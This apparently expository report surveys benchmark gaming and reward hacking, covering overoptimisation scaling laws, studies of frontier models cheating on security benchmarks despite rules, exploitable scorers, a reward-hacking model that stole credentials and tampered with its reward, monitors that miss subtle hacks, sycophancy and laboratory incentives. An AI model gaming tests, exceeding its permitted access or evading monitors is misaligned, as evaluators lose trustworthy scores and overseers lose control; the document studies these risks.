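Here *α* describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and *β* how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Setting the derivative to zero shows that under best-of-n, true reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at *d* = exp(*α*/*β* − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The next table uses the best-of-n curve with invented values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

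| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score would keep rising from row to row, so a developer who saw only that score would not know when to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

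When a proxy's errors are normally distributed, selecting on its score slows the rise in true reward but doesn't reverse it, so chance errors alone can't explain why true reward falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on.

Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than guessing. A language model with six billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated that splitting a run of length *d* into *k* equal stages, with the reward model retrained on fresh judgements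 for each stage, raises the final true reward by *βd* log *k*. They assumed that *α* and *β* stay the same throughout, but did not test this.

The main limitation is that the experiment defines the gold model's preferences as the truth, which leaves out the errors people can make by preferring an answer that only looks good.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits some newer methods, which train the language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. Adding a correction for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

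Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, no method can gain more than

**σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})**

where *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* the number of comparisons, *σ* the spread of true reward among possible answers and *p* the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms in the braces is smaller sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit, because the data do not contain enough information about which answers are better. Data help slowly. With *p* = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%.

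Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-a-logarithm rule explained between 97% and 99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. They advise letting optimisation grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The formula gives an upper limit on what the best possible method could gain, so it does not predict how far true reward falls when a developer optimises an ordinary proxy beyond the recommended amount.

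### How often current models take unearned credit

Current models, unlike those in the 2022 experiments, often deliberately look for flaws in the scorer. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 challenges from Cybench. In this benchmark, an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The models also had access to the web, where people had published solutions. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked the record of every attempt, and a person settled the cases on which they still disagreed.

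When given no instruction about cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Nearly all of the cheating was searching the web for the answer. Kouremetis and colleagues then repeated the test with an instruction to solve the challenges legitimately, and again with a list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure.

| Instruction | Tasks with a cheating attempt | Passes that involved cheating | All passes | Passes without cheating |
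|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 37.1% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 14.7% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Automatic failure | 8.5% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated the models' scores by up to five times. That estimate is too high, because a model that looks up an answer may also be able to find it unaided. Without an instruction to play fair, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, only eight of them without cheating, which the paper describes as 2.4-fold inflation. With the milder instruction, it passed 20 and cheated on none. Across all the models, the pass rate without instructions was 15 percentage points higher than the clean pass rate in the same condition, but only six or seven points higher than the clean pass rate when models were told to play fair. The smaller gap is a better estimate of how much cheating inflated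 their scores.

The term "cheating" is also harsh for the first condition, which had no rule against web searches. The stricter conditions are better evidence of disobedience. Even when threatened with automatic failure, eight models passed at least one challenge by cheating, and in seven cases a model referred to the rule before breaking it. The number of tasks on which models searched the web for answers fell from 161 to 25, but the number on which they searched the evaluation system itself rose from 15 to 20.

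Each model attempted each challenge only once per condition, so differences of four challenges or fewer between two results for one model could be due to chance. Kouremetis's blog post reports that the instructions made four models cheat more, but the full paper treats those increases as indistinguishable from noise.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in every model it checked, in tests with a defined scope and explicit rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, it tested five models, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues found that the same model attempted to cheat on 56.5% of tasks without an instruction and 8.7% under the strictest one. A cheating rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Neither group found that more capable models cheat consistently more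 or less. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI infers that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

The rate of reward hacking also depends on the task and the instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues cite earlier METR work that found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and more than 30% on research-engineering tasks. They also cite ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by violating the specification, where stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%. An instruction not to hack had a smaller effect on Claude Mythos Preview, whose hack rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5% without the instruction and 20.0% with it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for the model.

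Cheating can leave an evaluator without a usable score. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Its estimate of how long a task the model can handle therefore ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting estimate has a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR instead used other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

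### Flaws in the scorers

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit the scoring systems of eight well-known agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of them without solving a single task. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of computer use. The researchers blame poor isolation between the agent and the system that graded it. Kouremetis and colleagues describe a follow-up audit of ten benchmarks that found eight recurring kinds of flaw.

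The Berkeley agent was built only to find such flaws, so its scores do not measure how much credit ordinary models get by exploiting them. The scores are more relevant to training, because if a developer uses tasks with a similar flaw for reinforcement learning, a model needs to discover the exploit only occasionally for training to make it more common.

A scorer can also wrongly reject good work. SWE-bench Verified uses a project's own tests to grade a model's repair of a software fault. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes two kinds of faulty test that OpenAI named when it stopped recommending the benchmark in February 2026. Narrow tests reject a correct repair because it differs from the reference solution in a detail the task never specified, such as a function name. Wide tests check for behaviour that the task description did not mention. OpenAI found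 faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, which it chose because models often failed them. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 are faulty.

Narrow tests distort training as well as measurement, because reinforcement on such a test rewards memory and guesswork over repair.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited the benchmark's public tasks in July 2026, found about 30% of them broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Ganhotra notes that the best score on those tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Solving every sound task would give a model a score of about 70%, so the top result must include passes on at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be good repairs that happened to satisfy a bad test, but OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

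### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Reward hacking is more than a measurement problem, because a model that learns to game coding tests can also start to misbehave elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, as expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it also began to deceive and sabotage, although the researchers had not trained it to do either. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

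The wider misconduct depended heavily on how the training instructions described cheating. Strict prohibitions made the misconduct more likely. When the instructions presented the hacks as acceptable in that setting, the model still learned to hack, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. Researchers call giving this permission *inoculation prompting*. A plausible explanation is that without permission, the model earns reward by breaking a rule and so learns to break other rules too.

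This is consistent with the Dreadnode results, in which prohibitions reduced cheating, because Dreadnode gave its instructions to finished models, whose behaviour in the test had no effect on their training. In reinforcement learning, every violation that goes unnoticed earns reward. Inoculation protects against the spread of misconduct but leaves the benchmark score as inflated as before.

Later experiments produced different results on how far hacking spreads. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, the model had learned about hacks before training began. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to hack through reinforcement alone. That model sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments but showed very little other misconduct.

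In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used much more training, running a model comparable in size to Claude Opus through 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, left its permitted area, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. In other tests it tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous weapons advice because a grader would reward it. The original model never made unauthorised attacks in these tests. Yet Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved whenever there was no clear grader and no reward for misconduct, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or to earn reward beyond the task.

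These results are more consistent than they appear. In both experiments using reinforcement learning, the model tried to succeed at the task and showed no general malice. The models differed in what they would do to succeed, which may depend on the amount of training or the size of the model. Hacker-Opus is the more worrying case because it resembles a commercial model, but Qi and colleagues chose its training environments for their flaws. Comparing it with the starting model also does not separate the effect of hacking from the effect of extensive additional reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues are rightly tentative in calling reward hacking a plausible risk factor for the real security incidents of 2026.

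### The behavioural selection model

A model's behaviour in training does not show why it hacks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (December 2025), proposes explaining a model's behaviour through *cognitive patterns*, internal tendencies that each drive some of it. A pattern's actions have consequences, such as a high score, and some of those consequences lead training to strengthen the pattern or lead the developer to release the model that contains it. Mallen and Shlegeris predict that the patterns most likely to influence a released model are those whose actions in training do most to get them selected.

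A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that fit this description equally well:

- A **fitness-seeker** wants reward, or influence after release, for its own sake.
- A **schemer** has some other long-term goal and seeks selection because that will give it the power to pursue the goal.
- A **kludge** is a collection of habits that happened to earn credit in training, such as satisfying the tests by any means or flattering users, without a single aim behind them.

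All three hack when hacking raises the score, so the score can't distinguish between them. In the earlier example, the shortcut gained on genuine work because it earned credit 2.25 times as often, but patterns that earn the same credit grow at the same rate and keep their initial relative strength. More training on the same score would therefore not replace schemers with kludges, or the reverse. The result would depend on which pattern the model was more likely to have at the start.

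The three would behave differently after release. A kludge may do strange things in unfamiliar situations but is unlikely to carry out an elaborate new plan. A fitness-seeker would look for whatever now takes the place of a grader. A schemer might work against human oversight given a real opportunity. An evaluator can get some evidence of which pattern is present by changing the situation. Hacker-Opus behaved well without a grader, which fits a fitness-seeker whose goals are limited to the current task, but a schemer that recognised the test would also behave well.

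The behavioural selection model sorts the possibilities without estimating how likely each one is. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own aims, which may be the main influence on its motivations. An AI's motivations could also change after release if its copies communicate, remember and learn from one another, much as culture has changed what humans want since their evolutionary past. The argument that all the patterns behave identically in training depends on there being a single best way to earn the score. If several strategies do equally well, different motivations might lead to different behaviour in training, and evaluators could look for those differences.

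### Better scorers, penalties and hidden hacks

Repairing the scorer directly removes the reward for a shortcut. Kouremetis and colleagues cite the Reward Hacking Benchmark, a test of 13 models in which securing the environment reduced exploits by 87.7%. Removing impossible tasks should also help. AISI once gave a model a security task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to reach AISI's own systems from the open internet and set off an alarm. But repairing a scorer fixes only the flaws that somebody has found, and developers need very large numbers of training tasks.

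The alternative is to punish hacks when a monitor detects them. In the example at the start, genuine attempts succeed 40% of the time and the shortcut 90%. If detection only cancels the credit, the shortcut still earns a higher average score unless the monitor catches it at least 56% of the time. If detection also deducts one full mark, a detection rate of about 26% is enough to remove the shortcut's advantage.

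*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post, argues that developers don't have to secure every training environment, because a model will not hack if it expects hacking to leave it worse off. The post suggests using surprise checks and a monitor that adapts to new tricks to keep the model unsure whether it would be caught, and compares this to ordinary policing.

The comparison works only if a model can't learn to favor the hacks that are least likely to be caught. Suppose the monitor catches one hack 80% of the time and another 10%. With the one-mark penalty, the first earns −0.62 on average and the second 0.71, compared with 0.40 for genuine work. Training would eliminate the first hack and spread the second, even if the model had no information about the monitor, because reinforcement strengthens whatever goes unpunished. An adaptive monitor can learn to catch the second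 hack, but only after somebody has noticed it.

Discarding suspicious checkpoints has a similar effect. Suppose 70 of 100 candidates don't hack, 20 hack in ways a monitor catches 90% of the time, and 10 hack in ways it catches 20% of the time. If the developer rejects every candidate the monitor flags, about 80 remain, including two of the obvious hackers and eight of the subtle ones. The share of hackers falls from 30% to 12.5%, but most of those left are hard to detect. If hacking raises their scores, a developer that picks the top scorer from the 80 has a more than one-in-eight chance of choosing a hacker.

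Evidence from finished models suggests that detection is already difficult. AISI found that models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning or admit to it when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In its assessment of security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the problem, including a security task with no permitted solution. Anthropic also reports that biased reasoning has become less common in its successive models, and hypothesizes that improved training environments are the reason. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave misconduct in place but limit it to particular triggers, so ordinary tests could miss it.

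A falling rate of detected hacks is therefore ambiguous. METR writes that it would become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR also considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train its models against their written reasoning. Penalising a model for writing down a plan to cheat could teach it to cheat without writing the plan down, and the developer would lose one of its few ways to notice the cheating.

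## Teams inside a laboratory

In a large laboratory, the teams that choose a model's training data, its scorers and the checkpoint to release compete for computing time and a place in the final model. There is little direct evidence of what motivates these teams, because laboratories rarely publish how benchmark results affect budgets, promotions or pay. Branford and Kraft think widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

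The evidence for the public cases also varies in quality. Some cases are *documented*, meaning that the developer or the leaderboard's operator has published the facts. Others are *reported* by journalists who rely on insiders or internal papers. A few are only *alleged*, with no evidence that outsiders can check.

### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised an LMArena rating of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

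LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) illustrates the style with an answer to "What time is it?" that has bold text, emoji, bullet points and several options. LMArena then ranked the downloadable version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News.

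Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not say that the result was for a different model than the one it was giving away. In the statement that Willison quotes, LMArena announced new rules and said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model.

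A more serious allegation comes from an anonymous post quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. The post claimed that Meta's leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into post-training because the model was behind its rivals and an end-of-April deadline was approaching. The writer said they had resigned over it. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, called the claim that Meta had trained on test sets "simply not true".

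As he was leaving Meta, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. Neither account contradicts Al-Dahle, because a team can choose a separate variant for each benchmark without training any of them on the test questions.

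A team inflates its scores more by reporting its best variant on each benchmark than by choosing one variant for all of them. Suppose a team has five variants that are equally good on average, and that their scores on each of ten benchmarks vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. Reporting the best score on each benchmark raises the average by about 3.5 points. Choosing the single variant with the best average raises it by only 1.1 points, because each variant's high and low scores partly cancel out. The first method also yields a set of scores that no single variant can match. Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private entries on Chatbot Arena to Meta, so it had many variants to choose from.

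LeCun was senior at Meta, but The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that, by his own account, he had hardly been involved with the language models since the first Llama. He also thinks such models are a dead end and was leaving to start a company based on a different approach. His statement is good evidence that people inside Meta knew about the practice, but weaker evidence of who decided on it and why.

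According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg then "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. If so, the people responsible faced serious consequences, but only after outsiders had noticed the discrepancy. LeCun also complained that the product teams had passed over his researchers' new ideas for safe and proven options. In contest theory, a team that is behind has a reason to take risks, but LeCun describes a company that chose safe options while falling behind its rivals. His account is one side of a dispute over whose ideas should have gone into the product.

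### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has documented a different kind of failure, in which it released a model that did well on most of its tests and later had to withdraw it. The model was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it turned out to be *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

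OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company puts together a model update. Staff test many small post-training changes separately, combine those that help into one candidate and evaluate it. The sycophantic update included changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

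Several changes can cause a problem together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and three teams each add a signal that scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher. Each team that tests its signal separately will find nothing wrong, because the honest answer still leads by 0.6. With all three signals in place, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

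Before release, the candidate went through several kinds of test:

- **Offline evaluations**, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
- **A/B tests**, in which a small number of users tried the new model. They seemed to like it.
- **Hands-on testing** by experienced staff. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

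The testers' doubts were vague. Some worried about changes in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. No test required for release measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

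The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just used to train the model. If people click thumbs-up on agreeable answers, training produces more of them, and they then look like an improvement in the test. OpenAI conceded in an early statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

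Within two days of completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and it restored the earlier version the next day. OpenAI had previously used tests for problems such as deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop a release. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it had only qualitative evidence and the A/B tests looked good. It was also adding tests for sycophancy, planned to give hands-on testing more weight, and said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

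In OpenAI's account, the doubts counted for less than the positive results because only the positive results came as numbers. The account does not mention teams competing or staff gaming a score, but the same decision rule would favour a team whose work improves a measured quantity over one whose work prevents a problem that nobody measures.

### Rankings as targets for staff

A leaderboard can also become the explicit goal of a project. In July 2025, Business Insider reported, citing internal documents, that contractors working through Scale AI, which supplies training data, were helping to train xAI's Grok in web programming. The aim was to overtake Anthropic's Claude on WebDev Arena, where users vote on web pages built by competing models. The evidence is a news report, and the project is not clearly gaming, because practice at building web pages may also make a model better at building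 them for customers. The test would be whether Grok also improved on web projects unlike those that WebDev Arena's voters request.

Heiner, who works for Surge, a company that sells human evaluation, argues more broadly that laboratories keep optimising for a benchmark after human ratings have stopped improving. He blames marketing pressure, organisational politics and internal incentives. His claim fits the theory, but in his talk he names no team and describes no decision to support it. Surge also benefits if developers lose faith in cheaper tests.

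In 2026, Amazon closed Kirorank, an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by how much they used AI tools, so it is only an analogy for benchmark gaming. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that employees gave AI agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking. Some admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. Amazon's official explanation was that the leaderboard had achieved its purpose of encouraging people to use the tools.

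Amazon had told employees that this usage would not count in their performance reviews, according to Fortune (2026), but several suspected managers were watching anyway. At Meta, an employee built a similar ranking of about 85,000 workers by how many *tokens*, or pieces of text, their AI tools processed. The total passed 60 trillion in 30 days, an average of more than 700 million per worker. A ranking can therefore change behaviour without any official reward if people believe their superiors look at it. The same may be true of model builders whose benchmark results appear on an internal dashboard, though wasting tokens is much easier than raising a benchmark score.

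### Three teams and one training mixture

Even honest teams can agree on a choice that makes the model worse. Suppose a laboratory has separate teams for mathematics, coding and chat. Each supplies data for a shared training mixture, and managers judge each team by its own benchmark. The rest of the mixture is general data, which supports abilities that no benchmark measures and no team is responsible for, such as translating less common languages or admitting uncertainty.

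Suppose also that an ability gets 10√*x* points from an *x* per cent share of the mixture, so each extra per cent adds fewer points than the one before. Users value all four abilities equally.

| Share for each team | Share for general data | Each benchmark score | Unmeasured abilities | Total for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 44.7 | 63.2 | 197.4 |
| 25% | 25% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 200.0 |
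| 30% | 10% | 54.8 | 31.6 | 195.9 |
| 33.3% | 0% | 57.7 | 0 | 173.2 |

When the mixture starts at the first row, competition helps users. The teams ask for more space, and the mixture moves to equal shares, which is best for users.

Problems begin when the teams ask for still more data. If the coding team takes five percentage points of the data from mathematics, the coding score rises by 4.8 points, but the mathematics score falls by 5.3 and the mathematics team objects. The coding team can gain just as much by taking the five points from the general data, without any objection at the meeting. If all three teams do this, each gains 4.8 points, while the unmeasured abilities lose 18.4. A manager who watches only the benchmarks sees the average rise from 50 to 54.8 and has a reason to continue until no general data remain.

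Users who need the unmeasured abilities bear the loss. The developer may eventually lose their business, but it will have trouble tracing their departure to any one team's request. The example exaggerates the damage, because real training data often serve several purposes. Mathematical text may improve coding, for instance, and general abilities would not fall to zero. But if the general data contribute something the other data don't, the teams will tend to give them too little space.

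The laboratory could reserve a quarter of the mixture for general data and leave the teams to compete for the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this kind of restriction when part of a job is hard to measure. It doesn't require a new benchmark, but someone has to judge how large the reserve should be. Competition for a fixed amount of space also gives each team a reason to withhold help from the others.

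A manager may also choose the worse dataset even for the measured skills, because a team that reports the best of ten runs can beat a team with a better dataset and a single run. The manager could remove that advantage, on average, by repeating each team's chosen run once and comparing only the new results.

### How Ai2 chooses data and checkpoints

Open developers show most clearly how such choices work in practice. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its models along with their training data, code and long reports on how it built them.

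Nathan Lambert and colleagues (2024) describe Ai2's post-training method in *Tülu 3*. They first looked for the best data for each skill separately, ignoring the effect on other skills. They then combined these datasets and adjusted the mix where a skill lagged. This resembles the hypothetical laboratory, except that the same project judged the combined model on the full range of tests. The researchers also searched their training data for overlap with benchmark questions and removed any they found.

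They divided their benchmarks into a development group and an unseen group. They used the development group to choose data and methods, and did not look at the models' scores on the unseen group until they had made those choices. Many of the unseen tests covered the same skills as the development tests with different questions. These tests could show whether progress in mathematics, for example, was specific to one set of problems.

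The clearest warning came from instruction following. IFEval, a development benchmark, checks whether a model obeys simple constraints that a program can verify, such as avoiding commas. For the unseen group, Ai2 wrote a similar test with new constraints, and its models scored far lower. The new constraints may have been harder, so score inflation may not explain the whole gap. But the gap supports Heiner's objection that success on IFEval is useful only if it carries over to instructions users actually give.

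The researchers also repeated the supervised stage with different random seeds and kept the best run for each model size. Keeping the best run slightly inflates the development scores, but not the scores on the unseen tests, provided nobody used the test scores to choose the run.

Ai2 searched for Olmo 3's midtraining data in two stages. Researchers first mixed each candidate dataset with ordinary web text and tested it in short training runs that needed little compute. They then combined the promising datasets and tested the mixture in much larger runs. If the tests cover the affected ability, the second stage can catch a problem like OpenAI's, where changes that work separately cause harm together. For the largest model, Ai2 ran midtraining twice and averaged the parameters of the two resulting models instead of picking the one that scored higher.

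Olmo 3's four held-back benchmarks have the same purpose as Tülu 3's unseen group. Neither group stays useful for long, because researchers learn from the results where the model was weak. The next model's training data may reflect that knowledge even if nobody trains on the questions.

Ai2's reports describe its methods in detail, but not whether researchers argued over space in the training mixture or whether anyone's career depended on a score. A non-profit that publishes its data faces different pressures from a company that sells access to a secret model. Ai2's practice is good evidence that a laboratory can separate choosing a model from measuring it, but it doesn't show that commercial laboratories do so.

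### Schools judged by test scores

Schools offer much better data on how people behave when their employer judges them by a test. In the 1990s, Kentucky gave schools cash rewards for improving on a new state test and threatened those that fell behind. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) compared the gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils nationwide and carried no rewards for Kentucky's schools.

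Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a very large gain for two years, but scores on the national test did not rise. In mathematics, pupils improved on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the gains on the state test were about four times as large. Some of the difference could reflect material that only the state test covered, but that is unlikely to explain why a large gain on one reading test was absent from another.

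In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for outright cheating in Chicago's elementary schools. They searched for classes that had both scores that jumped one year and fell back the next, and unlikely patterns on the answer sheets, such as many pupils giving the same string of answers to difficult questions. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year, and found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

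Cheating at that rate could not have produced Kentucky's reading gains. If one class in twenty cheated and raised its scores by one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, one-fifteenth of the reported improvement. The two studies cover different states and tests, and the Chicago figure is a minimum, but the difference is so large that most of the inflation probably came from ordinary test preparation. Looking only for people who break rules could also miss most of the problem in a laboratory.

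The comparison with schools is limited because scores are easier to inflate in a laboratory. A teacher has one class and one official test a year, whereas a laboratory can train many variants of a model, test each as often as it likes and discard all but one. A model can also memorise far more test material than a child. But inflation can be easier to detect in a laboratory. A teacher can change answer sheets alone, while AI researchers usually share code and data that colleagues can inspect. A suspicious manager can also retrain a model from the same data.

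Chicago's 5% and Kentucky's fourfold gap are therefore not estimates of how many AI teams cheat or how large score inflation is on a coding benchmark. Koretz and Barron's method is more useful here. A laboratory could compare each team's gains on the benchmark that decides its budget with its gains on an unrewarded second test of the same skill. The second test has to stay unimportant to the teams, because they will have a reason to prepare for it once managers use it to set budgets.

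## Hidden, randomised and audited tests

Even when a test carries rewards, an evaluator can make preparation harder by hiding the tasks or drawing them at random, and can let people with no stake in the score check the result. These measures change what developers know and who checks the result, whereas tune-before-test equalises preparation.

### The evaluation game

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer that trains for whole tasks rather than memorising questions. A task can be anything from a single question to an entire benchmark. Society gives each task *f* a weight *μ(f)*, and the evaluator wants models that do well on the weighted average of all tasks but has tests for only some of them. The developer may know about others because it runs private tests.

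The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks.
2. The developer sees both and chooses a model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score, which is the developer's payoff.

If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer's payoff depends only on those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any such set, some possible combination of missing tasks and social weights makes the model that is best for the developer worse for society than another it could have built. The proof adds a missing task at which some other model excels and gives that task enough social weight to outweigh the rest. The developer still has no reason to switch models, because the new task earns no points. Better weights on the published tasks can't solve this, because the missing task isn't among them.

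Even under the theorem, a fixed, published test can work well if the training that raises its score also improves the capabilities the test doesn't measure.

Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps its tasks secret and draws one at random. The developer then maximises its expected score under its own beliefs about the tasks, so it has a reason to work on anything it thinks the evaluator might test, even if the evaluator has no test for it.

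Suppose that mathematics, coding, translation and medicine are equally valuable, and that the evaluator can test only the first two. The developer divides 100 units of training among the four skills, and *x* units of training in a skill produce a score of 10√*x* in that skill.

| Believed chance of each tested skill | Believed chance of each untested skill | Score on each tested skill | Score on each untested skill | Average for users |
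|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 30% | 20% | 58.8 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 68.6 | 17.1 | 42.9 |
| 50% | 0% | 70.7 | 0 | 35.4 |

The outcome in the last row also occurs when the evaluator publishes its tasks. In the first row, users get the best possible model, even though the evaluator never tests translation or medicine.

Truong and colleagues limit the loss to society, or *regret*, by

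**regret ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π)**

Here *π* is the developer's belief, and *B* is the largest difference in performance that any two models can show on one task. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the second row, the distance is 0.1 and *B* is 100 points, so the bound is 40 points. Users lose only one point. In the third row, the bound is 120 points, which is more than anyone could lose. Tightening a step in the proof halves the bound to 2*B* × TV, but that is still far above the losses in the table.

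The method depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator can test. Drawing one task at random from a published list would not change how a developer trains if it cares only about its expected score, because that score would equal the average over the list. The developer's expectations about which tasks will be tested also have to resemble society's needs, since a developer that expected mostly chess problems would train for chess.

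### What repeated tests give away

Leaderboards run the same kind of test again and again, and each round shows developers more of what the evaluator has. Truong and colleagues bound the regret after the developer has seen *m* tasks by

**4Bm/(m + |F|)**

where |*F*| is the number of tasks that matter to society. With 1,000 such tasks and 10 shown per round, the bound is 0.36*B* after ten rounds. It reaches *B* when *m* = |*F*|/3, after about 33 rounds. Regret can't exceed *B* anyway, so from then on the bound says nothing. The tighter version would last for 100 rounds.

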